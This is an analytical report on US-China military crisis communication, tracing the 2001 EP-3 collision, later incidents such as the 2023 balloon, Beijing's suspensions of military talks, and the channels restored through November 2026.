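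The exact times below come from the Congressional Research Service. The rest comes from the recollections of two US officials. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, gave his in The Wire China and in a longer interview with Georgetown University. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official, gave his in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). All times are Beijing time, on a Sunday.

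- 9:07 a.m.: The aircraft collide about 65 miles southeast of Hainan Island. The EP-3 falls thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regains control.
- 9:07 to 9:33 a.m.: The crew broadcast distress calls and hear no reply. They alert their own command and destroy what secret material they can.
- 9:33 a.m.: The EP-3 lands at Lingshui, a Chinese naval airfield on Hainan. The crew send a last message to say that they are down and okay, and armed soldiers surround the plane.
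- Mid-morning: Prueher hears the news while out in Beijing and hurries to the embassy. The Chinese foreign ministry is not taking his calls. He phones Secretary of State Colin Powell, who already knows.
- About 11 a.m.: Johnson arrives at the State Department in Washington, where it is late Saturday evening. Powell soon calls to ask him how to approach Beijing.
- Around midday: CNN is running the story every half hour. The embassy has asked for a meeting and heard nothing. The State Department decides to put out a short statement calling for the early release of the crew and plane.
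- About 9 p.m.: The foreign ministry urgently summons Prueher. Assistant Minister Zhou Wenzhong accuses the Americans of invading Chinese airspace, ramming the fighter and landing without permission, and demands an apology and reparations. Prueher rejects every point.
- About 10 p.m.: Beijing announces the collision publicly, some 13 hours after it happened.

Johnson puts the first meeting at 7 p.m., but he also remembers it as almost 12 hours after the collision, which fits Prueher's time better. Unnamed US officials also put the delay at almost half a day in the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001).

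During those hours US officials had to judge China's intentions from American intelligence alone. George W. Bush had been president for ten weeks, and the White House asked the CIA whether Beijing was testing him. Dennis Wilder, who ran the agency's China analysis, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that his analysts soon concluded that the Chinese pilot had acted on his own. Blair told the secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, much the same, because he saw none of the signs of a planned operation. Fortunately, both assessments were correct.

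The first day is the best evidence for the clearance explanation. The ministry took no calls, then summoned Prueher once it had a list of accusations ready. Johnson believed that Beijing had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations center, and he later heard that most senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Tang was changing planes in France. At a seminar in Beijing some years later, Blair learned that Hainan had sent the capital five different reports of what had happened. Chinese participants told him that officials hadn't called back because they hadn't decided what to do. This account is secondhand, but the admission is unflattering, which makes it more credible.

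### From the second day to the crew's release

American diplomats took much longer to reach the crew than to reach the foreign ministry. They arrived on Hainan on April 2 with the ministry's assurance that they could see the crew, but Chinese officers there made them wait. Brigadier General Neal Sealock, the defense attaché, reached the crew around midnight on April 3, nearly 63 hours after the collision. Johnson concluded that the foreign ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the military.

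In Beijing the two sides spent about two days arguing over blame. Prueher, a former naval aviator, explained why a slow propeller plane could not have rammed a fighter flying parallel to it. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counselor, recalls that some of the Chinese diplomats looked shocked, and he suspected they were realizing that their own military had deceived them. Mulvenon argues in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* that the PLA controlled nearly everything civilian leaders knew about the collision, which made it hard for them to question its story or soften their demands. He bases this mainly on a close reading of the Chinese press. The Congressional Research Service found that Jiang and his diplomats were in charge throughout and that military leaders followed them. Both accounts could be true if the civilians made the decisions but relied on the military's version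 of the facts.

Kenneth Lieberthal, an American China scholar who happened to be in Beijing, told Prueher that the Chinese would never admit fault and advised him to drop the subject. Powell reluctantly agreed. On April 4 he publicly expressed regret for the pilot's death and sent a letter to Vice Premier Qian Qichen. Jiang repeated the demand for an apology, then left that day on a tour of Latin America. By April 6 officials in both capitals were exchanging drafts of a letter.

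Prueher also doubted that the foreign ministry was passing his views upward. He turned to two men close to Jiang, the party official Dai Bingguo and the head of the Bank of China, Liu Mingkang, whom he had met over tea before the crisis. He called such contacts the "capillaries" of the system. He doesn't know which of them made a difference, but finding them in the middle of the crisis would have been harder.

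The episode ended with a carefully worded letter. On April 11, in *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, Prueher (2001) asked Tang to tell the pilot's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He was also very sorry that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance, but he admitted no fault for the collision. Tang wrote in his memoirs that his language experts considered "sorry" an apology when one government says it to another. Each government could describe the letter to its public as it needed to. The 24 crew members flew out on the morning of April 12.

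After the first evening, Beijing's delay had more to do with bargaining and displeasure than with working out a position. It had its demands ready by 9 p.m. on April 1 and kept to them for ten days. Wilder says that Jiang, his foreign minister and his defense minister would not come to the phone. Johnson thought the process had stalled because nobody could decide anything while Jiang was away, and he remembered progress resuming when Jiang came back around April 9. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Jiang was not due home until April 17. If he kept to that schedule, he approved the deal from abroad, so his absence did not make a deal impossible.

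The Chinese scholar Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, blames the diplomatic standoff more on both sides' mishandling of the incident than on the collision itself. He criticizes Beijing for holding the crew so long, and Washington for sending three destroyers to the South China Sea and for Bush's blunt public statements. American officials conceded to the Los Angeles Times that by talking only about their own crew, they may have seemed indifferent to the lost pilot.

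The military channels did little throughout. The defense ministries had no hotline yet. The Pentagon suggested using the MMCA as a basis for discussing the collision, but Beijing declined and put its foreign ministry in charge of the follow-up talks on April 18 and 19. The United States resumed reconnaissance flights on May 7. A chartered Russian cargo plane had carried the EP-3 home in pieces by early July. Blair, whose command ran the flights, says that Chinese pilots behaved much better after the flights resumed.

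### The USS Decatur, September 2018

On September 30, 2018, the American destroyer USS Decatur sailed close to two Chinese-held reefs in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, to challenge China's claims there. According to the US Navy, the Chinese destroyer Lanzhou came within 45 yards of the Decatur's bow, and the Decatur turned to avoid a collision.

The two crews reached each other immediately by radio. According to a transcript later published in the press, the Chinese crew warned the Decatur that it would suffer consequences if it didn't change course. The Americans answered that they were conducting innocent passage, the right of a ship to pass peacefully through another state's territorial waters. The close approach ended when the Decatur maneuvered clear. The US Navy then called the Chinese ship's conduct unsafe and unprofessional, and China's defense ministry said the Lanzhou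 had lawfully warned off an intruder.

Neither government announced a call on the Defense Telephone Link, so the case is not a good test of why calls go unanswered. The US defense secretary, Jim Mattis, had planned to visit Beijing that October, but the visit fell through during a wider quarrel over sanctions and arms sales. This looks like a show of displeasure, though the near-collision was not its main cause. Mattis met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Singapore on October 18.

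The crews talked by radio, as the Rules of Behavior encourage, and each understood what the other wanted. The ships still nearly collided, apparently because the Chinese captain was trying to force the American ship to leave and the American captain intended to stay on course for as long as he safely could. Faster communication between their capitals would probably have changed little in those few minutes.

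### General Milley's calls, October 2020 and January 2021

In the autumn of 2020, Chinese leaders feared a direct American attack before the November presidential election, according to the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*. The paper lists the episode among the serious crises in US-China relations, although no ships or aircraft collided. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told the Senate that intelligence reports had alerted Washington to this fear.

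Milley called General Li Zuocheng, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, on October 30, four days before the election. The Chinese side requested another conversation on December 31, before a crowd stormed the US Capitol on January 6, and the two men spoke on January 8, 2021. Milley testified that his message both times was to stay calm and that "we are not going to attack you". The immediate concern passed when the election and the change of president on January 20 went by without an attack.

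The calls caused controversy in Washington when Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described them in their 2021 book *Peril*. Critics accused Milley of acting without President Trump's knowledge, and objected to his telling Li that he would call before any attack. Milley replied that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed the October call, that civilian officials had helped to arrange the January one, and that several colleagues had listened to each. The dispute was about his authority and his choice of words, and nobody doubted that he had reached Li.

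Neither explanation of silence gives a reason to expect a refusal here. Beijing was worried and had a strong reason to hear what an American commander would say, and it had no particular American action to punish by refusing the call. The staffs also had time to arrange the conversations, so Li could obtain clearance and prepare his remarks. Most importantly, the problem was a false belief about American intentions, which a conversation could address.

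The calls' effect on Chinese thinking is less certain. The detailed accounts are American, and the request in December suggests that Beijing still wanted reassurance after the first call. Milley's call on October 30 also repeated what other Americans had already told Li's colleagues. The two militaries' new working group on crisis communications had met on October 28 and 29, and a Chinese defense ministry spokesman said publicly that the Pentagon had denied any intention of creating a military crisis. The message was probably easier to believe when the most senior American officer repeated it through a separate channel.

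### The balloon, February 2023

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a large Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States for several days. The United States called it a surveillance craft, while China said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had blown off course.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with Wei Fenghe immediately after the shootdown, and Beijing declined. The Pentagon disclosed the refusal on February 7. Two days later, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman said Beijing declined because the United States had used force against the airship and had failed to create a proper atmosphere for the two militaries to talk. Wilder says that President Biden also repeatedly sought contact with Xi Jinping during the episode but never spoke to him.

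Secretary of State Antony Blinken did meet China's top foreign policy official, Wang Yi, in Munich on February 18, and each repeated his government's complaints. Austin and Wei never spoke about the episode. The two governments reached no agreement to end it, and it became part of the wider freeze in military contacts that had begun in August 2022.

This case best supports displeasure as the explanation for a refusal. China's foreign ministry had published its explanation of the balloon, with an expression of regret, on February 3, so the government had a position before Austin called. It was also able to talk to Americans when it chose to, and its spokesman gave disapproval as the reason for refusing. Wilder leans toward the clearance explanation, and says his Chinese contacts tell him, "Our system does not allow for that kind of free play." That may well be why a Chinese minister would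 avoid an unscripted call on the first day, but it doesn't explain why Beijing was still defending the refusal on February 9, by which time Wei could have had a script.

A permanently staffed line might have shortened the silence on April 1, 2001, by several hours. It could not have helped Austin, because the Chinese defense ministry received his request and clearly refused it.

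## Why does Beijing suspend military talks, and what brings them back?

When Beijing refused Austin's call about the balloon, it had already kept most regular military meetings suspended for six months to protest Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It had cut back military contact in protest several times before, usually after an American arms sale to the island. In 2007 it refused to hold that year's maritime safety meeting and turned American warships away from Hong Kong, including two minesweepers in distress. It suspended some exchanges again after another sale in October 2008. David Sedney, a Pentagon official, flew to Beijing that December to restart them but failed, according to the Congressional Research Service. He returned in February 2009 and secured a round of policy talks, but the PLA was still complaining about arms sales.

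### The break of 2010

On January 29, 2010, the Obama administration notified Congress of five arms sales to Taiwan. The $6.4 billion package included Patriot missiles, Black Hawk helicopters and Harpoon anti-ship missiles, according to China Brief's *Shangri-La Dialogue Highlights Tensions in Sino-U.S. Relations*. The next day Beijing threatened to postpone some military exchanges and talks between deputy ministers on security and arms control. It also threatened to sanction the American firms involved and to let the dispute affect its dealings with Washington on international problems.

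The state-run China Daily described the military part as a suspension of all planned exchanges. Wu (2010), in *China to halt military exchanges with US*, reported that General Chen Bingde, the PLA's chief of general staff, would no longer visit the United States that year. In practice, the suspension was less complete. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in February that he knew of no activity under way that China had called off. The major visits had only been tentative. The aircraft carrier USS Nimitz visited Hong Kong that month. The PLA did decline to host some American military students, and it skipped a conference at the US Naval War College. In May it received Admiral Robert Willard, the US Pacific commander, although a Chinese admiral used the occasion to berate the Americans.

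The most visible refusal came in June. Defense Secretary Robert Gates was going to Singapore for the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual conference of defense ministers, and asked to visit Beijing afterward. China replied that the timing was inconvenient. Gates told the conference that the break "makes little sense", since the United States had armed Taiwan for decades and did not support its independence. He added that interrupting military ties would not change American policy toward the island, as VOA reported. General Ma Xiaotian, the PLA's deputy chief of staff, answered that Washington had created the obstacles itself, through the arms sales, surveillance off the Chinese coast and US laws that restrict contact with the PLA. According to The Hindu, he also said that China had suspended contacts only at the highest level.

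Beijing may have had reasons besides arms sales for refusing Gates's visit. South Korea had just accused North Korea of sinking a South Korean warship, and Beijing was still supporting North Korea. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Chinese officials may have found the arms sales a useful excuse to refuse a visit that would have been awkward anyway.

By September the PLA wanted to resume all exchanges. Officers held the annual maritime safety meeting in Honolulu in October, and Gates arrived in Beijing on January 9, 2011, ten days before President Hu Jintao's state visit to the White House. The PLA had invited Gates partly to improve the atmosphere for that visit.

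The PLA responded more narrowly to the next major sale, in September 2011. It postponed a trip by Willard, a tour by the US Army Band, an anti-piracy drill and a medical exercise, but by December it was hosting senior defense talks in Beijing. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2010) had already suggested why Beijing might prefer limited measures. Chinese officials may have found that when they canceled everything in earlier disputes, they lost control of the exchanges, which were then harder to restart than they liked.

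### The measures of August 2022

Beijing was less restrained after Pelosi's visit. On August 5, 2022, it announced eight countermeasures, set out in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It canceled three sets of military meetings:

- a talk between theater commanders
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks
- the MMCA meetings on maritime safety.

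It also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and counternarcotics, as well as talks on climate change.

In 2010 Beijing mainly withheld visits by top officials, and the maritime safety meeting went ahead that autumn. In 2022 it canceled the meetings where officers discussed safety, but its list of cancellations did not include the Defense Telephone Link or meetings between ministers. Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, still met in Cambodia later that year. A Chinese defense ministry spokesman could therefore say in May 2023 that China had never suspended military engagement as such, which was literally defensible but incomplete. The Pentagon complained that month that China had turned down or ignored multiple requests for standing dialogues and nearly ten for working-level meetings, according to The Korea Times'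 *China declines meeting with US defense chief* (2023).

### Li Shangfu and the American sanctions

Wei's successor, General Li Shangfu, had been under US sanctions since 2018 for buying Russian weapons. When the Pentagon proposed that he meet Austin at the Shangri-La Dialogue in June 2023, Beijing declined. The Pentagon said the sanctions did not stop Austin from doing official business with him.

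PLA officers confirmed that the sanctions were one reason for the refusal, the South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue*. When a reporter asked about the sanctions, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning gave a broader answer, saying Washington should "immediately correct its mistaken actions" and create the right conditions for talks, according to the newspaper's *China says US must 'correct its mistaken actions'*.

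The two men shook hands at the opening dinner but had no further exchange. Austin told the conference the next day that "dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity", according to BenarNews' *US defense secretary 'deeply concerned' about China's unwillingness to engage*. Lieutenant General Jing Jianfeng, a senior PLA officer, replied that nobody could reasonably "stir up provocations and show muscles" while claiming to want crisis management. *China refutes US blame on difficult military exchanges* (Jiang, 2023) also quoted Li Yan, a scholar at a Chinese state research institute, who said that asking for dialogue with a minister while punishing him under American domestic law showed a logic of "might is right".

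The objection was at least partly about status, because a minister who agrees to meet while under sanctions may appear to accept them. But Washington had sanctioned Li years before he became defense minister, so Beijing knew about the problem when it chose him. Neither government had to give way, because Li lost his post and his successor, Admiral Dong Jun, was not under sanctions.

### The restoration, from November 2023

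Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. They agreed to resume high-level military communication, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and the MMCA meetings, and to have theater commanders talk by telephone. They also agreed to set up a counternarcotics working group and hold government talks on AI.

The two readouts differ slightly. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes the commanders' calls as "resuming". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the calls separately from the contacts to be resumed. It adds that the military contacts would return "on the basis of equality and respect". That wording left Beijing grounds for stopping them again. At the same meeting, Xi told Biden that the United States should stop arming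 Taiwan, and Biden said that America's one-China policy had not changed.

The contacts then returned over ten months:

- December 21, 2023: General Charles Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department. Brown pressed for the other meetings and for a line to the theater commanders, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2023). The Chinese defense ministry called the results positive in CGTN's *China-U.S. military video call 'positive and constructive,' says China* (2023).
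- January 8–9, 2024: Michael Chase, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, hosted Major General Song Yanchao at the Pentagon for the 17th Defense Policy Coordination Talks. Kuramitsu describes this as the two militaries' first formal meeting in person since January 2020.
- April 3–4, 2024: The MMCA working group met in Honolulu, with Colonel Ian Francis of the US Army leading the American side. It had last met in December 2021, by video, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command.
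- April 16, 2024: Austin and Dong spoke by video. Austin had last held such a conversation with a Chinese defense minister in late 2022.
- May 31, 2024: Austin and Dong met for about an hour in Singapore. The Pentagon's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting* (2024) records plans for a working group on crisis communications by the end of the year.
- September 10, 2024: Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, held the first theater commanders' call, by video, with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command.
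- September 14–15, 2024: Chase went to Beijing for the 18th Defense Policy Coordination Talks, this time with Major General Ye Jiang.
- September 25, 2024: China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice.

The commanders' call would probably be the most useful of these contacts after a collision, and it took the longest to arrange. Brown had asked for it in December, and at the end of May Austin still expected it "in the coming months." When the call took place, only one of the two PLA commanders joined it. The absent commander led the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan.

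Beijing gave the missile notice by choice, at a time when it was willing to talk. The 2014 notification memorandum has no provision on launches, so Beijing could withhold notice of the next one.

### Two partial breaks

While these contacts were returning, Beijing let talks on nuclear arms control lapse. The two governments met on the subject in November 2023, the same month as the Woodside summit, but China then declined a follow-up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. No second meeting of that kind had taken place by late 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, although officials had met quietly that year about American allegations of Chinese nuclear testing.

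Beijing probably gave up little by dropping these talks. Its traditional position was that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts in their much larger arsenals before China joined any arms control. Meanwhile, it continued the policy talks and the maritime safety meetings, even though its complaint about Taiwan applied equally to them. The arms sales explain Beijing's anger, but its choice of which talks to stop also seems to have depended on what it wanted from each.

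On November 19, 2026, Xi, President Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement listed no steps to limit arsenals. Xi's own statement did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, and that omission may matter more if the dialogue begins.

The other partial break came in November 2024, when Dong declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. Beijing again cited arms sales. In late October Washington had announced two possible sales to Taiwan, one of air defense systems for up to $1.16 billion and one of radars for up to $828 million. An American official told Robertson that he doubted the explanation, and pointed out that Beijing had previously blamed sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's trip.

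The timing also makes it doubtful that the sales required Beijing to break off talks. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), officers from both sides met in Qingdao, China, for the annual MMCA session on November 6–8, after Washington had announced the sales. Xi met Biden in Peru the same week that Dong turned down Austin. Beijing may have been sincerely angry, but it refused only one prominent meeting and kept the useful ones. This was closer to its conduct in 2011 than in 2022.

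### The case for conditions, and the case against

Beijing expects political agreement to come before military contact. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization, which called the two countries' approaches "diametrically opposed". American officials start with lower-level contact and hope to build up to agreement on strategy, while the PLA wants leaders to settle strategic questions before specific activities begin. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, made a similar point about transparency in 2011, saying that Western militaries expect it to produce trust but the PLA needs trust before it can be transparent.

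Arms sales break the political condition because, in Beijing's eyes, Washington is arming one part of China against the national government. An American request for safety talks then looks to Beijing like a request for help managing a danger that Americans keep creating. Defense ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said, "Dialogue cannot be without principles, and communication cannot be without a bottom line." He also accused Washington of paying lip service to communication while ignoring China's concerns (Jiang 2023, *US 'fully responsible' for difficulties, Defense spokesman says*).

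Beijing may also have a less principled motive. Kurt Campbell, a former American official, argued in 2014 that China deters opponents by keeping them uncertain, whereas the United States prefers to display its strength. If he is right, some Chinese officers would see a disadvantage in letting the Americans understand them too well.

Washington replies that safety talks protect both sides' crews and should continue whatever else is in dispute. Ships and aircraft still meet during political disputes, when one side is more likely to misread the other. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in 2011 that military contact should be neither a reward nor a punishment. American officials also reject the complaint about arms sales, saying the weapons are defensive and help keep the balance across the Taiwan Strait as China builds up its forces.

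The United States has not always followed its own advice. It suspended military contacts in 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. After the 2001 collision, Donald Rumsfeld stopped visits to China by American ships and aircraft, explaining that "it really wasn't business as usual". But he kept some contacts, and the Pentagon had offered to discuss the collision under the MMCA. The American position is therefore more consistent if it covers only safety talks, not visits or ceremonial events. By that standard, Beijing's cancellations in 2022 look worse than its refusals in 2010 or 2024.

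### What has Beijing gained?

None of the suspensions produced the change in American policy that Beijing demanded. After the 2007 suspension, the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, which China had just barred from Hong Kong, sailed home through the Taiwan Strait. The Bush administration notified Congress of more arms sales in October 2008. Another major sale followed in 2011, after the 2010 suspension. After the 2022 suspension, the United States continued to arm Taiwan, and in May 2024 Austin told Dong that American forces would keep flying and sailing wherever international law allowed.

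The best evidence for a US concession is from 2009, when President Obama did not notify Congress of any major arms sales to Taiwan. He might have been trying to avoid another break in military talks, but he was also new in office. He approved five sales at once in January 2010, so Beijing gained a delay at most.

Beijing may still have gained something in negotiations. American officials often said they wanted the talks back, which allowed China to present their return as a contribution of its own. At Woodside, Xi could offer to restore meetings that his government had canceled fifteen months earlier. In April 2024, a senior American defense official said of the exchanges that followed the summit, "They're not asking us for anything in return", and added that the United States was offering nothing (Robertson 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). But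 the military channels had returned at the summit alongside agreements on drugs, AI and climate, so it is hard to tell whether Washington made concessions on other issues to get them back.

Some American skeptics conclude that US officials create this leverage by showing too openly how much they value the talks. If officials asked for talks less often, Beijing would probably gain less from suspending them. But that would not restore any safety meetings in the meantime, and crews at sea would bear the risk.

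Suspending talks also has drawbacks for Beijing. The Congressional Research Service called it counterproductive because it raised tension and most affected the US Navy, the service that most favored contact with the PLA. China also did not retaliate against Taiwan, which had asked for the weapons.

Military talks resumed most fully around meetings between presidents. Gates's trip in January 2011 prepared the way for Hu's state visit, and the talks of 2024 carried out what Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside. Pacific Forum traces the Woodside agreements to the two presidents' meeting in Bali, Indonesia, in November 2022, three months after Beijing's countermeasures. If that is right, the balloon interrupted a recovery already under way. This pattern fits the PLA's view that agreement starts at the top, and it suggests that a defense secretary is unlikely to end a suspension on his own by repeatedly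 asking for a meeting.

The behavior of Chinese pilots seems to have followed the same political decisions. The two-year count of more than 180 risky intercepts started before the suspension. *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea* (Baldor, 2024) describes footage of one from May 2022, more than two months before Pelosi's trip. American officials said the unsafe behavior around their forces stopped after November 2023, the month of the summit, though the officers responsible for maritime safety did not meet until the following April. But Chinese ships kept using water cannons against vessels from the Philippines, an American ally that had no part in the Woodside agreement.

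## What military contact has been restored since 2025?

Most of the channels that Biden and Xi had reopened were still available when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The maritime safety officers met that April. Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* describes the meeting as the first working-level military talks of Trump's second term.

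Contact between ministers took longer to restore. In May, Dong Jun skipped the Shangri-La Dialogue, missing a chance to meet the new US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Beijing sent a delegation from the PLA's National Defense University instead. Bloomberg's *China Defense Minister Skips Singapore Forum Attended by Hegseth* (2025) reports that China's defense minister had not missed the forum since 2019. The spokesman who announced the delegation also said that China valued its defense relations with the United States and was open to communication at different levels, so the minister's absence was not a suspension of contact. Baird Maritime connects the slow recovery to several months of tension over trade. Earlier interruptions had mostly been about Taiwan.

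### The defense chiefs' talks in 2025

Hegseth and Dong first spoke by video on September 9. According to the Chinese account, carried by Al-Monitor (2025), Hegseth had asked for the call and Dong wanted military ties based on "equal respect". Hegseth told Dong that Washington did not intend to provoke conflict. In late October he told The Washington Times (2025) that he expected to meet Dong in Malaysia, but that the plan could still fall through.

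Hegseth and Dong met for about 75 minutes in Kuala Lumpur on October 31, the day after Trump and Xi talked in South Korea. Hegseth expressed serious concern about Chinese naval activity around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Voices Concern Over China’s Naval Activity Near Taiwan* (2025). Dong asked for "concrete action" to support American statements that the United States was not containing China or seeking conflict, according to The Star's *US defence secretary joins Trump on China trip in rare diplomatic move* (2026).

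On November 1 Hegseth wrote on X that he had spoken to Dong again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China*. Fox News quotes him as saying the two had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate any problems that arise", and that more meetings on the subject were "coming soon". He did not say which channels.

Two meetings followed before the end of the year, both part of existing series. Maritime safety officers met in Honolulu on November 18–20. In December, Alvaro Smith, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, and Major General Ye Jiang held the 19th Defense Policy Coordination Talks in Washington. These talks are supposed to be held yearly, but the previous round was in September 2024, so this one came about three months late. Neither military announced any work on a new channel that winter.

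Both sides published accounts of the Honolulu meetings. The American account implies that somebody is behaving badly, while the Chinese ones suggest that two competent crews might misread each other. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) describes discussions between operators about reducing the risk of "unsafe and unprofessional encounters", the language Washington uses when it complains about Chinese pilots and captains. The Chinese navy's statement, reported by CGTN (2025), said that the talks were held "on the basis of equality and respect" and that the officers had reviewed typical encounters and compliance with the Rules of Behavior. A week later, in Xinhua's *China says Hawaii meetings add positivity to military relations with US* (2025), a Chinese defense spokesman said the aim was to avoid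 misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither side's accounts identify any encounter that the officers discussed.

The American delegation also included the US Coast Guard, but the American notice lists only PLA representatives for China. The meeting reviewed rules that, in China's view, do not cover the Chinese coast guard.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Hegseth flew to Beijing with Trump on May 12, 2026. He was the first US defense secretary to visit China since Jim Mattis in June 2018 and, according to the South China Morning Post, the first to accompany a president there since Richard Nixon's trip in 1972. Chinese experts interviewed by Wang and Wei took his presence as a sign that both governments wanted better military communication. They expected Dong to join the summit talks, and one source thought the two defense chiefs might meet separately.

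The summit produced few visible military results. Hegseth and Dong had a brief exchange at the state banquet, according to The Star's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way for Hegseth's China* (2026). According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "make better use of communication channels", including those between the militaries. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists no military result. It covers the new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, farm exports, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, along with the phrase about strategic stability. The omission may reflect the intended audience more than the talks, since the fact sheet's title refers to American workers, farmers and industry. But if the presidents had settled anything specific about military channels, the White House could easily have included it.

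The Pentagon then planned to send a delegation led by Elbridge Colby, its undersecretary for policy, to Beijing to prepare for a separate visit by Hegseth. Colby ranks well above the deputy assistant secretaries who usually lead the policy talks, and one source told the South China Morning Post that the trip would make the contact more strategic.

The lower-level meetings continued, and the MMCA working group met in Honolulu on May 28–29, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). The Shangri-La Dialogue opened in Singapore on May 29. Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) described the Chinese delegation as even lighter than the previous year's. Its leading figures were Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the National Defense University, and Cui Tiankai, a former vice foreign minister. In his speech there, Hegseth asked Asian allies to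 spend more on defense in response to China's "historic military buildup" but did not mention Taiwan, according to Michigan Public's *Hegseth urges Asian leaders to boost military spending against China* (2026).

### The Eastern Theater commander

In 2026, Admiral Samuel Paparo met Yang Zhibin, the commander of China's Eastern Theater Command, in person at a conference of defense chiefs in Victoria, Canada. It was the first bilateral meeting between holders of their two posts. The Eastern Theater Command had been the most important gap in the contacts restored in 2024, when its commander did not join a September video call with Paparo.

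Paparo presided over the meeting with General Jennie Carignan, Canada's chief of the defence staff, according to *Who's who at the annual Indo-Pacific Chiefs of Defence conference* (Pugliese, 2026). Beijing had sent a professor to Singapore in May, but it was willing to send an operational commander to this meeting even though the United States was a co-host.

The two men agreed on little. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news service, both said that open senior channels were important for reducing the risk of misjudgment and for safe, professional conduct between their forces. Its summary does not mention a telephone line, a schedule of calls or a further meeting. Paparo also met senior figures from 15 other countries over the three days, so he and Yang probably had little time for detail. Still, they now know each other. Prueher's experience in 2001 suggests that this can help, although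 the men he turned to were close to China's president.

Zhi News, a Chinese outlet, went further in a commentary. It said that direct communication was returning in the East China Sea and around Taiwan, with new arrangements to follow, and that the US and Chinese militaries would together keep the peace in the strait and restrain "Taiwan independence". The claim about communication is reasonable, if optimistic. The claim about joint action in the strait would alarm Taipei, and nothing in the reported conversation supports it. Washington has presented these contacts as a way to avoid accidents and has not offered to help Beijing in its dispute with Taiwan.

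### The promise of a memorandum, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23–25 produced the first specific military commitment of Trump's second term. Afterward, both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) had reported a few days before the visit that the two sides were discussing better channels.

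*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results published by Xinhua, reports that the two militaries agreed to finish, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. They will also keep cooperating in the search for the remains of missing American service members in China. Both items appear in a closing paragraph, after eight numbered results that include the AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel.

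Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, attributes the memorandum to China's foreign ministry and calls its one-page statement light on details. The commitment has no deadline. The list leaves open whether the new document would replace the 2015 procedure for hotline calls or operate alongside it, and whether it would be binding, which the 2014 memoranda are not. The memorandum would fix the main weakness of the Defense Telephone Link if it set a short deadline for answering in a crisis or created a line that a duty officer always answers, but it would add very little if it only repeated the value of communication.

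### The November meetings

The working group that would naturally draft such a memorandum met in Washington on November 2–3, 2026. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, published its account within two days. China's defense ministry described the meeting on November 13, in response to a reporter's question. The table compares the Pentagon's account, as Newsroom America carried it, with the ministry's statement in Global Times (2026).

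| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The annual working group | The fourth meeting |
| Participants | Cynthia Carras and Senior Colonel Wang Wei | No names |
| Purpose | Reducing risks between the two countries | Carrying out the presidents' consensus; avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation |
| Agreed | That practical communication measures are important to advance | Nothing specific |
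| Discussed | Additional channels for managing crises; quick and effective ways to communicate | How to strengthen communication |
| The promised memorandum | No mention | No mention |
| Next steps | More discussion of key defense issues in the coming months | A hope that Washington will follow through on the consensus and help manage differences |

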